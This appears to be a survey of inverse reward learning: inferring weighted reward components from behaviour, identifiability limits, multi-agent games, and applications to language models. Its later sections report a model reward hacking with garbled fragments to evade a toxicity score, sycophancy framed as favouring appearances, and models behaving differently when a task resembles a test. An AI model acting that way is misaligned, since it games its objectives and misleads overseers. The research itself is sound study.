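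Bans don't always carry over from one agent to another either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods tend to recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures. A car moving at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Careful drivers will never be 30 metres from a wall at that speed, so the algorithm will ban that state. A car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second can stop in 25 metres, so the ban is needlessly strict for that car. The ban would be too lenient for a car with worse brakes. Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee covers only states that are off limits in both the old and the new environment.

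### Limits that bend and limits that come first

Shah and colleagues give speed limits as an example of a constraint that all drivers share. Their method, MOCI, would work poorly on real speed limits because it can ban only states that nobody visited, so one speeding driver would be enough to rule out the limit. They acknowledge that MOCI can't represent a rule that people usually follow but sometimes break.

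In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023) infer limits that demonstrators satisfy on average over an episode. They assume a known reward and adjust the constraint until an agent that obeys it behaves like the demonstrators. Their tests included real highway driving. Such a soft limit protects less than a ban, because a driver who is careful elsewhere can take a large risk and still keep the average down. Yue and colleagues accept that their safety guarantee doesn't extend to soft limits, but they argue that a learned cost still works better than a penalty when the reward changes.

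A designer can also set a limit on the probability of an accident. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends an earlier single-agent method to Markov games. The method learns rewards from demonstrations, then checks whether the resulting behaviour meets a requirement, such as a less than 5% chance of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps. The designer chooses this requirement, so it isn't evidence of the limit the demonstrators had in mind.

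Safety could also come first in a ranking, so that a driver compares options by risk alone and considers progress only to break ties. Given the three original options, this driver always waits, and so does any consistent driver whose progress weight is less than a third of their risk weight. A large enough risk weight can always reproduce the ranking for a short list of options, but it may not for a continuous range. For example, if the driver can choose any amount of progress p from 0 to 1, at a risk of p², the safety-first driver chooses 0. A weighted sum is highest at p = wp/(2ws), or at 1 if that is smaller, which is above 0 for any positive progress weight wp and finite risk weight ws.

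A more practical ranking treats all risks up to some level, say 0.2, as acceptable, and then maximizes progress. A driver using this ranking merges gently, as would a driver who bans every option with a risk above 0.2. The two differ when every option is too risky. If a stalled lorry raises the risks of going, merging gently and waiting to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the ban permits no action, while the driver using the ranking waits because that is the least risky option.

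Behaviour can support a strict ranking of safety above progress but can't confirm it. If a consistent driver turns down 0.3 extra progress to avoid 0.01 extra risk, their risk weight must be at least 30 times their progress weight. Turning down even more progress to avoid the same risk would raise that minimum, but a large enough finite weight would still explain the choice.

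## Can behaviour settle the weights at all?

Even when a reward is a weighted sum, very different weights can fit the same behaviour equally well. A weight is identifiable if enough behaviour of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Identifiability depends more on which options the demonstrator had than on the amount of data.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The all-zero reward is a problem in games too. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2024) that if every outcome gives every player zero reward, any behaviour is an equilibrium. The usual remedy is to restrict payoffs to a formula with a few parameters. A weighted sum is such a formula, but it still allows the all-zero reward because all the weights can be zero. A Boltzmann model solves this, since zero weights then fit only someone who chooses at random.

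The overall size of the weights is harder to settle, because Boltzmann choices depend only on the product of the weights and the consistency β. If one driver's fitted weights are twice another's, the first may care twice as much about everything or may choose more consistently. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the rewards and the players' consistency together in competitive games. But since different pairs of values predict the same choices, any such estimate needs a convention, such as fixing the length of the weight vector.

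Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Suppose a taxi driver gets a bonus for each kilometre closer to the destination and loses the same amount for each kilometre further away. If the remaining distance goes from 5 km to 3, then 4, then 0, the reductions are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The reductions on every other route from the same start to the destination also add up to 5, because the intermediate distances cancel. The bonus therefore can't affect the choice of route, so nobody can tell from the routes whether the driver gets it.

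In general, give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this term to the reward:

Φ(s) − γ × (expected potential of the next state)

If behaviour continues forever, or ends where the potential is zero, the added terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every plan from that state gains the same amount, so the demonstrator's choices stay the same.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) starts from the theorem that, given one demonstrator's policy, an analyst can pick any value for each state and still find a reward that fits perfectly. On a grid of 100 cells, that leaves 100 free numbers. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data are, if the reward can depend on both state and action.

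### What a short list of components can and can't repair

A combination of named components causes this problem only if it matches a shaping term for every action in every state. With four actions on the 100-cell grid, it must satisfy 400 equations. An analyst with five components can adjust only 105 numbers, the five weights and 100 potentials. Unless many of the equations are redundant, they can all hold only if the five weights are zero.

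The coincidence is more likely than it sounds, however, because people choose components for their meaning. "Progress towards the destination" is a natural choice, and in the taxi example it is exactly a shaping term. It doesn't cause this problem in the merging example because the three options differ in how much progress they make.

Behaviour can't settle the weights of two components that are always proportional, even when both are named. If every option's risk were half its progress, the driver's reward would be (wp − ws/2) × progress. A driver with a weight of 6 on progress and 8 on avoiding risk would then behave exactly like one with weights of 2 and 0, even though only the first cares about risk. Behaviour also can't reveal the weight of a component that isn't on the list.

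### The covariance test

In the maximum-entropy model, a single test detects both shaping terms and components that move together. It uses the covariance matrix of the component totals, which determines the curvature of the log-likelihood. If an analyst changes the weights by a vector u, the log-likelihood curves downwards in that direction at a rate equal to the variance of u·f(ζ), the change in a trajectory's total reward.

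If this variance is zero, the change adds the same amount to every trajectory's total reward. The normalising sum cancels that amount, so the predictions stay the same. If the variance is positive for every nonzero u, the likelihood can have only one peak. The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when the covariance matrix has full rank, that is, when no nonzero weighted combination of the component totals is constant across trajectories. The taxi bonus violates this condition because its total is the same on every route. The condition is also violated when risk is always half of progress, because progress minus twice the risk is then always zero.

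Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that the directions that make no difference do not depend on the demonstrator's weights, so an analyst who knows the environment can run the test before collecting any data.

Their version covers environments with chance, where the ordinary covariance can be misleading. Suppose minutes of rain is a component with its own weight, and a driver can't choose when to travel. Rain varies from trip to trip, so the covariance matrix may have full rank, yet a driver who hates rain drives just like one who enjoys it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore count only the variation that comes from the agent's own choices. For each action, they calculate how much the expected total of each component differs from its average over the agent's possible actions,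 then add up these differences along the trajectory.

### How much ten merges reveal

The merging driver passes the test, but not comfortably. Faster options are also riskier, and over the driver's choices progress and risk have a correlation of 0.91. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of the covariance matrix of the totals, divided by the number of demonstrations. For this driver it gives the following figures:

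| | Estimate | Standard error after 10 merges | Merges needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress weight wp | 6.1 | 4.0 | about 420 |
| Risk weight ws | 7.3 | 4.3 | about 350 |
| Ratio ws/wp | 1.2 | 0.33 | about 75 |

An approximate 95% interval for wp runs from −1.6 to 13.9, so ten merges aren't enough to show that this driver likes progress. If progress and risk were uncorrelated but varied as much as before, the standard error of wp would be 1.7. If their correlation were 0.99, the standard errors of both weights would be about three times those in the table, and the observer would need about nine times as many merges to bring them back down.

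The driver's behaviour determines the ratio of the two components' weights much better than it determines either weight alone. An overestimate of one weight usually comes with an overestimate of the other, and these errors partly cancel in the ratio. This is useful because the ratio determines which options the driver prefers.

These standard errors are rough because there are only ten observations. A driver with exactly the fitted weights would have about a 21% chance of never going, or never waiting, in ten merges, and neither record would have a finite best fit.

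Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give guarantees for limited samples, measuring errors in the weights by how much those errors affect behaviour. When the model is correct and actions have predictable results, the average squared error on this measure is roughly proportional to the number of components divided by the number of demonstrations, which is another advantage of a short list. They prove that no method can do much better. However, errors that barely change behaviour count for little on this measure. For example, a driver's wp and ws can both be far too high while the predicted merges look nearly right.

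Their guarantee also covers demonstrators who don't fit the model, but the estimates then approach the weights that best imitate the demonstrator, and those weights may not describe what the demonstrator wants.

### Watching in more than one environment

A term that cancels in one environment generally doesn't cancel in another where actions have different effects. Rolland and colleagues use this to remove the ambiguity that shaping causes. They consider two demonstrators who have the same reward but act in different environments, and prove that an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if a matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states.

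In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a 100-cell grid where moves were 40% random in one environment and 20% random in the other. On that grid, two demonstrators in the same environment were enough if they discounted the future at different rates.

This approach fails when the state includes a variable that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can then identify an unrestricted reward. They also show that named components can still solve the problem, using a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. With an unrestricted reward and two environments, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, which leaves 247 free numbers besides the usual constant.

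They then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its new investment. The extended matrix, which includes these components, had rank 803, which is twice the number of states plus the number of components. The observer could therefore recover the three weights (1, 1 and −1) exactly. The observer could not have recovered a weight on productivity itself, just as with the minutes of rain.

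An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that if a demonstrator in a new environment would provide no further information about the reward, every reward that fits the old environments also leads to optimal behaviour in the new one. On a windy grid, demonstrators in four environments with different winds were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other distribution of winds, even though the reward was still ambiguous. In the investment model, two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour when the random shocks were 15 times those in the more volatile of the two.

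The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it does. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin that grows with the estimation error. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* found that estimating the probabilities reduced accuracy only slightly in a test game with eight states, but larger environments would need far more data.

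Finding two demonstrators who want the same thing may be harder. Two drivers rarely have identical weights, so differences in their preferences could be mistaken for effects of the road. Watching one driver in two different cars would be safer. Rolland and colleagues similarly suggest watching one expert adapt as the environment changes.

### Choosing the situations

An observer who can design the situations can learn much faster. Rolland and colleagues credit the first studies of identifiability to Amin and Singh, who let the learner choose the environments and could then recover the reward to within a constant.

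The merging driver shows why it helps to choose the situations an agent faces. If a perfectly consistent driver always merges gently, ws/wp must lie between 0.75 and 3, and watching the same merge again adds nothing. An observer who can change how risky it is to go can narrow that range. Going gains 0.3 progress over merging gently, so if it adds 0.16 risk, the driver goes only if the ratio is below 0.3/0.16, or 1.875. That is the middle of the range, so either choice rules out half of it. Repeating this with a new level of risk each time narrows the ratio to a range about 0.002 wide in ten merges. A driver who sometimes makes mistakes would have to be watched for more merges. The experiment would be unsafe on a real road but could be run in a driving simulator.

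### What a single equilibrium leaves open

In a game, the observed behaviour may not show how an agent would respond to moves that the others never made. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the feasible set, the set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Its example is the stag hunt, where two hunters each choose between a hare and a stag, which takes both of them to catch. The observer sees both hunt stag every time. The table gives one hunter's payoffs in the true game and in two other games from the feasible set. The other hunter's payoffs mirror them.

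| This hunter | Other hunter | True game | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

The record requires only that the first row be at least as high as the second. Under alternative A, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Under alternative B, one hunter choosing stag and the other hare becomes an equilibrium. In the true game, both would get nothing from that outcome, and either could gain by switching.

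The feasible set is this large because the true game has two equilibria and the record contains only one. If the observer also saw pairs who hunted hare together, the last row would have to be at least as high as the third, which would rule out both alternatives. But finding even one equilibrium of a Markov game can take an impractical amount of computation, and the players may never play the other equilibria.

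Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, for any algorithm that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there are games where agents trained on that reward settle into the wrong behaviour. Under the true reward, one of these agents could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by changing its behaviour, which is the same order as the total discounted reward.

Named components can rule out some of these alternatives. Suppose a hunter's reward is a positive weight times the meat he gets, minus another positive weight times his effort. Hunting stag always takes one unit of effort, and it brings four units of meat if both hunters do it and none otherwise. Hunting hare brings one unit of meat and takes no effort. If the other hunter hunts hare, hunting hare is therefore better than hunting stag by the sum of the two weights. The observer knows this without seeing that situation, because the same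 weights apply to every outcome.

Noisy play also helps, because every hunter sometimes tries everything. Freihaut and Ramponi work through a case where the hunters share the same payoffs but differ in consistency, and the observer knows how consistent each one is. One hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Let x be the advantage of stag when the other hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the other hunts hare. The two hunting rates give

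- 0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58
- 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

The solution is close to the true values, x = 3 and y = 1. But if the hunters had different payoffs, there would be four unknowns and still only two equations.

The shortage gets worse in larger games. In a two-player game with ten states and five actions per player, an unrestricted reward for one player has 250 entries, while that player's policy provides at most 50 equations. In the later version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can in general identify only an agent's reward averaged over the other agent's moves.

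They also show that a new opponent can serve as a new environment, but their theorem assumes that the agent's average reward is the same against both opponents. That is plausible if opponents matter only by changing the state, such as by blocking a road, but less plausible if they affect the reward directly. In another result, they recover the full reward when it splits into one term for each player's action. The conflict term in the two-car example doesn't split this way, because it multiplies the two drivers' pushes.

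With a weighted sum, the observer can count equations to check whether behaviour settles the weights. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for two players with directly opposed interests, so both players' choices provide information about the same weights. If the players have m and n actions, a noisy equilibrium gives m + n − 2 equations. The weights are unique if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights, so a one-shot game with three actions each can determine at most four weights. If there are too few equations, the method returns a set of weightings that fit, which is less misleading than a single arbitrary answer. When each player has their own weights, only that player's choices provide information about them. A driver who can only go or brake then provides one equation per situation, enough to determine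 one weight.

### New opponents

Fu and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head for a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. In the recorded games, the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight.

A method that solves a separate inverse problem for each driver learns only the payoffs against the move the opponent actually made. If the learned reward ignores the opponent's move, as in the naive version, it must rank going straight first for the second driver, whatever the first driver does. Two drivers trained on that reward would crash, even though it explains the recorded games perfectly.

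Good performance in the original game is therefore weak evidence of good performance against new opponents. Fu and colleagues also tested a chase in which one agent tries to reach a landmark while another pushes it away. When the agents were trained on the learned rewards, the most either could gain by changing strategy averaged about 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random behaviour. This is close to an equilibrium, but the agents faced the same kind of opponent as in the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which requires the best return an agent can achieve to be nearly the same under the learned reward as under the true one, however the other players behave.

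One way to meet this standard is to watch the same agent play against different opponents. Fu and colleagues explore restricting the reward instead, until behaviour can identify it, as in an auction where the only unknown is how much the item is worth to each bidder. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is then to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whoever else takes part, so a rational bid reveals the bidder's valuation.

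Some current methods don't try to find the unique true reward. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from recordings of social behaviour and looks for one representative reward per agent. It counts a reward as compatible if it makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what the agent expects the others to do. In the game of Chicken, for example, a reward for always going straight would count as compatible.

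## Do the recovered weights mean what their names say?

Behaviour can determine weights only for the components on the analyst's list. Suppose an analyst watches the ten merges but records only progress, not risk. The driver averaged 0.70 progress, exactly the average expected from choosing at random among the three options. The best-fitting progress weight is therefore 0, although it is 6.10 when risk is on the list. The faster options are also riskier, so without risk in the model, the driver's taste for progress and dislike of risk cancel out, and the driver looks indifferent to progress.

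Leaving out progress instead is just as misleading. The best-fitting risk weight drops from 7.32 to 0.92. The fitted model predicts waiting 39% of the time, more than any other action, but the real driver waited twice in ten merges.

With enough data, a poor fit can show that a component is missing from the list. The progress-only model gives each option a probability of one third. A driver who chose that way would have about an 8% chance of merging gently in at least six of ten merges, so ten merges are weak evidence that something is missing. After 100 merges in the same proportions, adding risk to the list makes the record about 2.8 million times as probable.

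### Units and importance

A weight also depends on the units of its component. If the analyst measures risk in percent, its weight falls from 7.32 to 0.0732. The driver's behaviour is the same, but the progress weight goes from slightly smaller than the risk weight to 83 times as large.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by how much its component typically varies. Over this driver's merges, the standard deviation is 0.19 for progress and 0.17 for risk, which gives scaled weights of 1.16 and 1.28, whatever units the components are measured in. But the scaled weights depend on the road as well as the driver. If every risk were a third as large, the scaled risk weight would fall to 0.48, even though the driver minded each unit of risk as much as before.

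Another remedy is to take one choice at a time and multiply each weight by the difference between the options in that component. Going instead of merging gently gains 1.83 from progress and loses 2.93 from risk, so risk outweighs progress. Merging gently instead of waiting also gains 1.83 from progress but loses only 0.73 from risk, so progress outweighs risk. Which of the two this driver cares about more therefore depends on the options being compared.

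The problem is worse when the components share no common unit, like money and environmental damage. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies language models playing games that affect both. It rescales the environmental outcomes so that, at standard stakes, their attainable range equals the average range of attainable earnings. This makes the weights comparable, but the comparison depends on that choice of scale.

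### Mistaking a habit for a preference

The analyst must also assume how people make mistakes, and a wrong assumption can distort the weights even when the list of reward components is complete. Suppose the merging driver has the usual weights but one time in five isn't paying attention and waits. This driver goes 16% of the time, merges gently 48% and waits 36%. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choices would infer a progress weight of 2.50 and a risk weight of 4.62. The ratio of risk to progress rises from 1.2 to 1.85, so the analyst would mistake inattention for caution.

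A different road would expose this error. If every risk were a third as large, the analyst would predict that the driver goes 42% of the time, but the driver would actually go 53% of the time. More merges on the same road wouldn't expose it, because two weights can reproduce three probabilities exactly.

People who compare trajectories can also behave in ways the model doesn't account for. Drago and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat a refusal to choose as irrational and discard it. This removes some of the comparisons in which objectives conflict most, which are the most informative about how a person trades off those objectives.

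Abels and colleagues estimate players' mistakes together with the weights. In their model, a player can discount the future, plan only one round ahead, repeat their last action, choose imprecisely, or occasionally choose at random. A version that assumed almost perfect planning and choice predicted new decisions worse on every measure. But the extra flexibility can make the weights ambiguous. A player who contributes little to a common fund may not care about others or may not see the later benefits, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always separate the two.

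### Repairing the list

When a component is missing, a person can teach it to the robot by demonstrating it, as in a method described earlier. Sapora and colleagues instead search over reward programs written by a language model, so a program can include terms nobody listed in advance.

Researchers can also compare many lists of reward components. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley and Zhang, 2025) studied how people divide payoffs with a stranger, and selected a seven-parameter reward from 526 candidate forms. Most people put a reliably positive weight on the stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as much. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. This reversal may be a real fact about people or a result of the chosen form, since the weight on inequality depends on the formula's other terms. With 526 candidates, some will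 also fit well by luck, so the selected form needs testing on new choices.

Sometimes two sources of information about the same person disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. The standard approach multiplies the two likelihoods, which works badly when at least one source is confidently wrong. If one source puts a weight at 0 and the other at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the product is a bell curve centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The analyst ends up more confident than either source alone would justify, in a value to which both gave almost no probability.

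Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined distribution to give some probability to compromises. In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, and the options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. What she says implies that saving an hour is worth $9 to her, while her past bookings imply about 11 cents. The fastest flight is best at $9 an hour, and the cheapest is best at 11 cents. But if an hour is worth between 25 cents and $1.33, the $2 flight is best, and between $1.33 and $3, the $6 flight is. An assistant that considered only $9 and 11 cents would never offer either of these two flights.

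Multitask Inverse Reward Design combines two sources of reward information into a distribution over possible rewards. Ideally, the distribution would cover the possibility that each source is right about some components and wrong about others. With five components that already makes 32 combinations, and an agent that gives weight to all of them may be too uncertain to do anything. The method therefore looks for rewards that fit behaviour in between what the two sources recommend. In a toy environment, it struck a reasonable balance between caution and usefulness. However, a method that trusts agreement between sources will go wrong if both agree on something undesirable.

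When the disagreement is between people, it may reflect personal style. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward of a person using strategy i as

R_i = R_0 + α_i × S_i

where R_0 is a task reward that everyone shares, S_i is the reward for that strategy, and α_i says how much the strategy counts. In table tennis, everyone wants to return the ball but players favour different strokes. The method keeps each person's total reward close to the shared one, on the assumption that experts put the task first. In simulated tasks, the recovered task reward correlated highly with the true one.

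Here too, the labels depend on who is in the data. If every driver in a sample is cautious, the method will count caution as part of the task. Adding one reckless driver could make it count some of that caution as style instead, even though the cautious drivers haven't changed.

### Tests of a label

A good fit to the original behaviour is only weak evidence that a label is accurate, as the inattentive driver shows. Correct predictions in a new setting are better evidence, especially if explanations that made the same predictions in the original setting make different ones in the new one. Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen experiment was this kind of test, because it used the inferred rewards in new partners.

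Intervening on one component is a more direct test. If a weight really applies to risk, changing only the risk of one option should change the agent's choices by a predictable amount. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the other car, should have no effect.

User studies can test whether a label matches what people mean by the word. In their user study, Hwang and colleagues measured whether a robot's behaviour suited a described situation, but readability depends on whether someone who reads the weights can then predict what the robot will do.

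### Language models and rewards without names

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times and change one detail. However, some of the work infers rewards with no named components. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the reward from the models' output. They paired text from before and after training and looked for a weighted sum that scored the later text higher. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

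Joselowitz and colleagues write that each feature has "a clear, human-interpretable meaning", but the features are a neural network's internal activations, which have no names. Eight versions of the reward from different stages of the fitting did similarly well, although some gave toxic text strongly negative scores and others gave clean text strongly positive ones. The researchers see these versions as reflecting different human preferences. But adding the same constant to every score turns one pattern into the other without changing which text scores higher, so at least part of the difference doesn't reflect a difference in preferences.

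*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a Bayesian version to show how uncertain the recovered reward is. Bou, Patel and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and update the distribution over rewards after each. They then use the recovered reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model cheated by producing fragments such as "Edit.And...." to avoid toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. So a reward can look reasonable when it is used to score existing text and still fail when a model is trained on it.

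Their uncertainty checks are less convincing. The distribution narrowed with each round, but Bayesian estimates usually narrow as data accumulate, even when the model is wrong. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. When the reward is a weighted sum, its uncertainty is a kind of squared distance, so a high correlation is nearly guaranteed. In both studies, the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, but an outside auditor may not know this.

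### Weights planted on purpose

A stronger test of named weights is to plant them and see whether they can be recovered. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each make one type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each type of option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights.

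They then gave the models 50 new choices per character and fitted weights to the answers. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 and 0.87. A correlation below 1 could mean that the models hadn't fully learned the weights or that the fitting hadn't fully recovered them, so this is a good result for both steps. It is also close to a best case, because the options had exactly the five listed attributes and the examples followed a weighted sum.

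Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to the models' choices. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the original models' guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. Training on accurate reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

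*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models may have recalled a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing how they decide. An accurate stored fact is enough to check a label, but a model might keep repeating it after its behaviour has changed.

### The reason a model gives

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares stated and revealed weights in models where nobody had planted them. Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four attributes. The models also had to name the attribute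 that mattered most.

The researchers tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. For every combination of model and topic, they fitted four weights to the model's choices on 400 problems, then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time. A rule that weighted all attributes equally did 11% worse, so the differences between the fitted weights help predict the choices.

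The attribute with the largest fitted contribution matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch comes from cases where the two largest contributions were close. The fitted and named attributes differed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% when the contributions were far apart. The models were also inconsistent, naming the same attribute only 62% of the time in two answers to reordered or repeated versions of the same problem.

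Freedman and Toni tested which account was better on 314 cases where the fitted weights and the model's own answer pointed to different attributes. They either removed one attribute from the description or set it to "medium" for both options, then checked whether the choice changed.

| Attribute changed | Choice changed after removal | Choice changed after setting to medium |
|---|---|---|
| The one the weights pointed to | 59.2% | 59.6% |
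| The one the model named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

This is the best evidence so far that fitted weights in language models measure what their names say, because it comes from changing one component at a time. The fitted weights also passed a test in which the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The fitted model picked that attribute as decisive in fewer than 2% of cases.

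The test covered only three combinations of model and topic, and the options were short lists of ratings. A model that prefers options rated "safety: high" may not act safely when safety takes effort and the word "safety" doesn't appear.

### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues looked at harder trade-offs, with three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote a player's reward as

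m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × (gap between the payoffs) + e × environment

where m, e and the size of q add up to 1, and a negative q means that the player likes inequality. When a is 0 the player ignores the partner's payoff, and when it is 0.5 both payoffs count equally, which is an altruism level of 1.

Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In one, players contribute to a common fund. In another, they contribute to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs, partners and length of play over 500 scenarios per game. A player's choices reveal their altruism level, a. For example, suppose each token put into the fund returns 0.4 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. The contributor loses 0.6 per token, so, leaving aside inequality and the environment,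 they should contribute only if a is above 0.75.

They also gave the models 15 questionnaire-style tests, mostly established ones from research on people, in which a model might divide money with someone or pay to retire emission permits. They fitted the same formula to the answers.

The two sets of weights differed. On the questionnaires, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, the weight a was close to zero for every model, and the weight on the environment was much lower. Failing to plan ahead can't fully explain the gap, which remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. In that round, weights fitted to the questionnaires consistently predicted that the models would keep less for themselves than they did.

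Partners still did fairly well in two of the games, but this isn't evidence of altruism. Avoiding a shared loss protects both players, and taking too much of the resource lowers everyone's returns, so a selfish player who understands the rules will often help their partner too.

### Being kind and looking kind

In their study of polite remarks, Murthy and colleagues gave separate weights to informativeness, the listener's feelings and how the speaker appears to others. Prompting models to make someone feel good mainly raised the weight on appearances, though judging by the names, it should have raised the weight on feelings. The balance that the models tried to project also shifted towards kindness. Among people, the weight on appearances was lowest when they were trying to be kind.

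Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy, with high weight on seeming kind and little on the listener's feelings. That reading is natural if the labels are right, but the formula was designed for people, and the same result could mean that feelings and appearances aren't separate components in a language model. The researchers accept that other goals may describe language models better.

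Other results support the labels. The researchers trained two open models on different collections of human or synthetic feedback and tracked the weights during training. Data that emphasized harmlessness and helpfulness led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings, and data that emphasized truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on being informative. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The fitted weights also predicted new answers better than random weights did (average squared error of 0.03 versus 0.06), though random weights are easy to beat.

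### The model's goals or the prompt's?

Abels and colleagues also told their models what to care about. They described 23 sets of priorities in ordinary language, such as caring only about one's own earnings, and compared the inferred weights with the intended ones. (The table uses the letters from the formula, and averages over the models.)

| Intended weight | Inferred from games | Inferred from questionnaires |
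|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| a = 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| m = 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| m = 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| m = 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The method recovers extreme weights well, which suggests that the labels are roughly right, but it recovers intermediate weights badly. One can hardly tell a model instructed to give payoffs a third of the weight from one instructed to give them half by looking at how they play the games. The inferred weights also depend on the game. Models told to care only about the environment had an inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. In the second game, restraint can both protect the resource and raise earnings, so a player's choices may not show which of the two it is after.

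There is a reasonable case for calling these weights goals, because they predict new choices and the results carry over between games. A model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the intended priorities. But Abels and colleagues transferred the fitted habits and mistakes along with the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed on their own.

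Freedman and Toni take a modest position based on superficialism, the philosophical view that having a belief means showing a stable pattern in what one says and does. They argue that models have something like local priorities within a particular kind of decision. By the same standard, whether a model has a goal depends on how stable the pattern is. A few sentences of instructions can move a model's altruism from 0.05 to 0.93, and even without them, its altruism depends on whether it is filling in a questionnaire or playing a game. These weights therefore describe a model in a particular role more than they describe the model itself.

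The recovered weights may also reflect a more stable goal that is missing from the list of components. Suppose a model puts a large, constant weight on doing what its prompt seems to call for. It would follow whatever priorities it was given, share generously when a task looked like a test of generosity, and play to win when a task looked like a game. Its inferred altruism would then change from one task to the next even though the model had not, much as the driver's progress weight fell to zero when the analyst left out risk. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their results can't rule this out.
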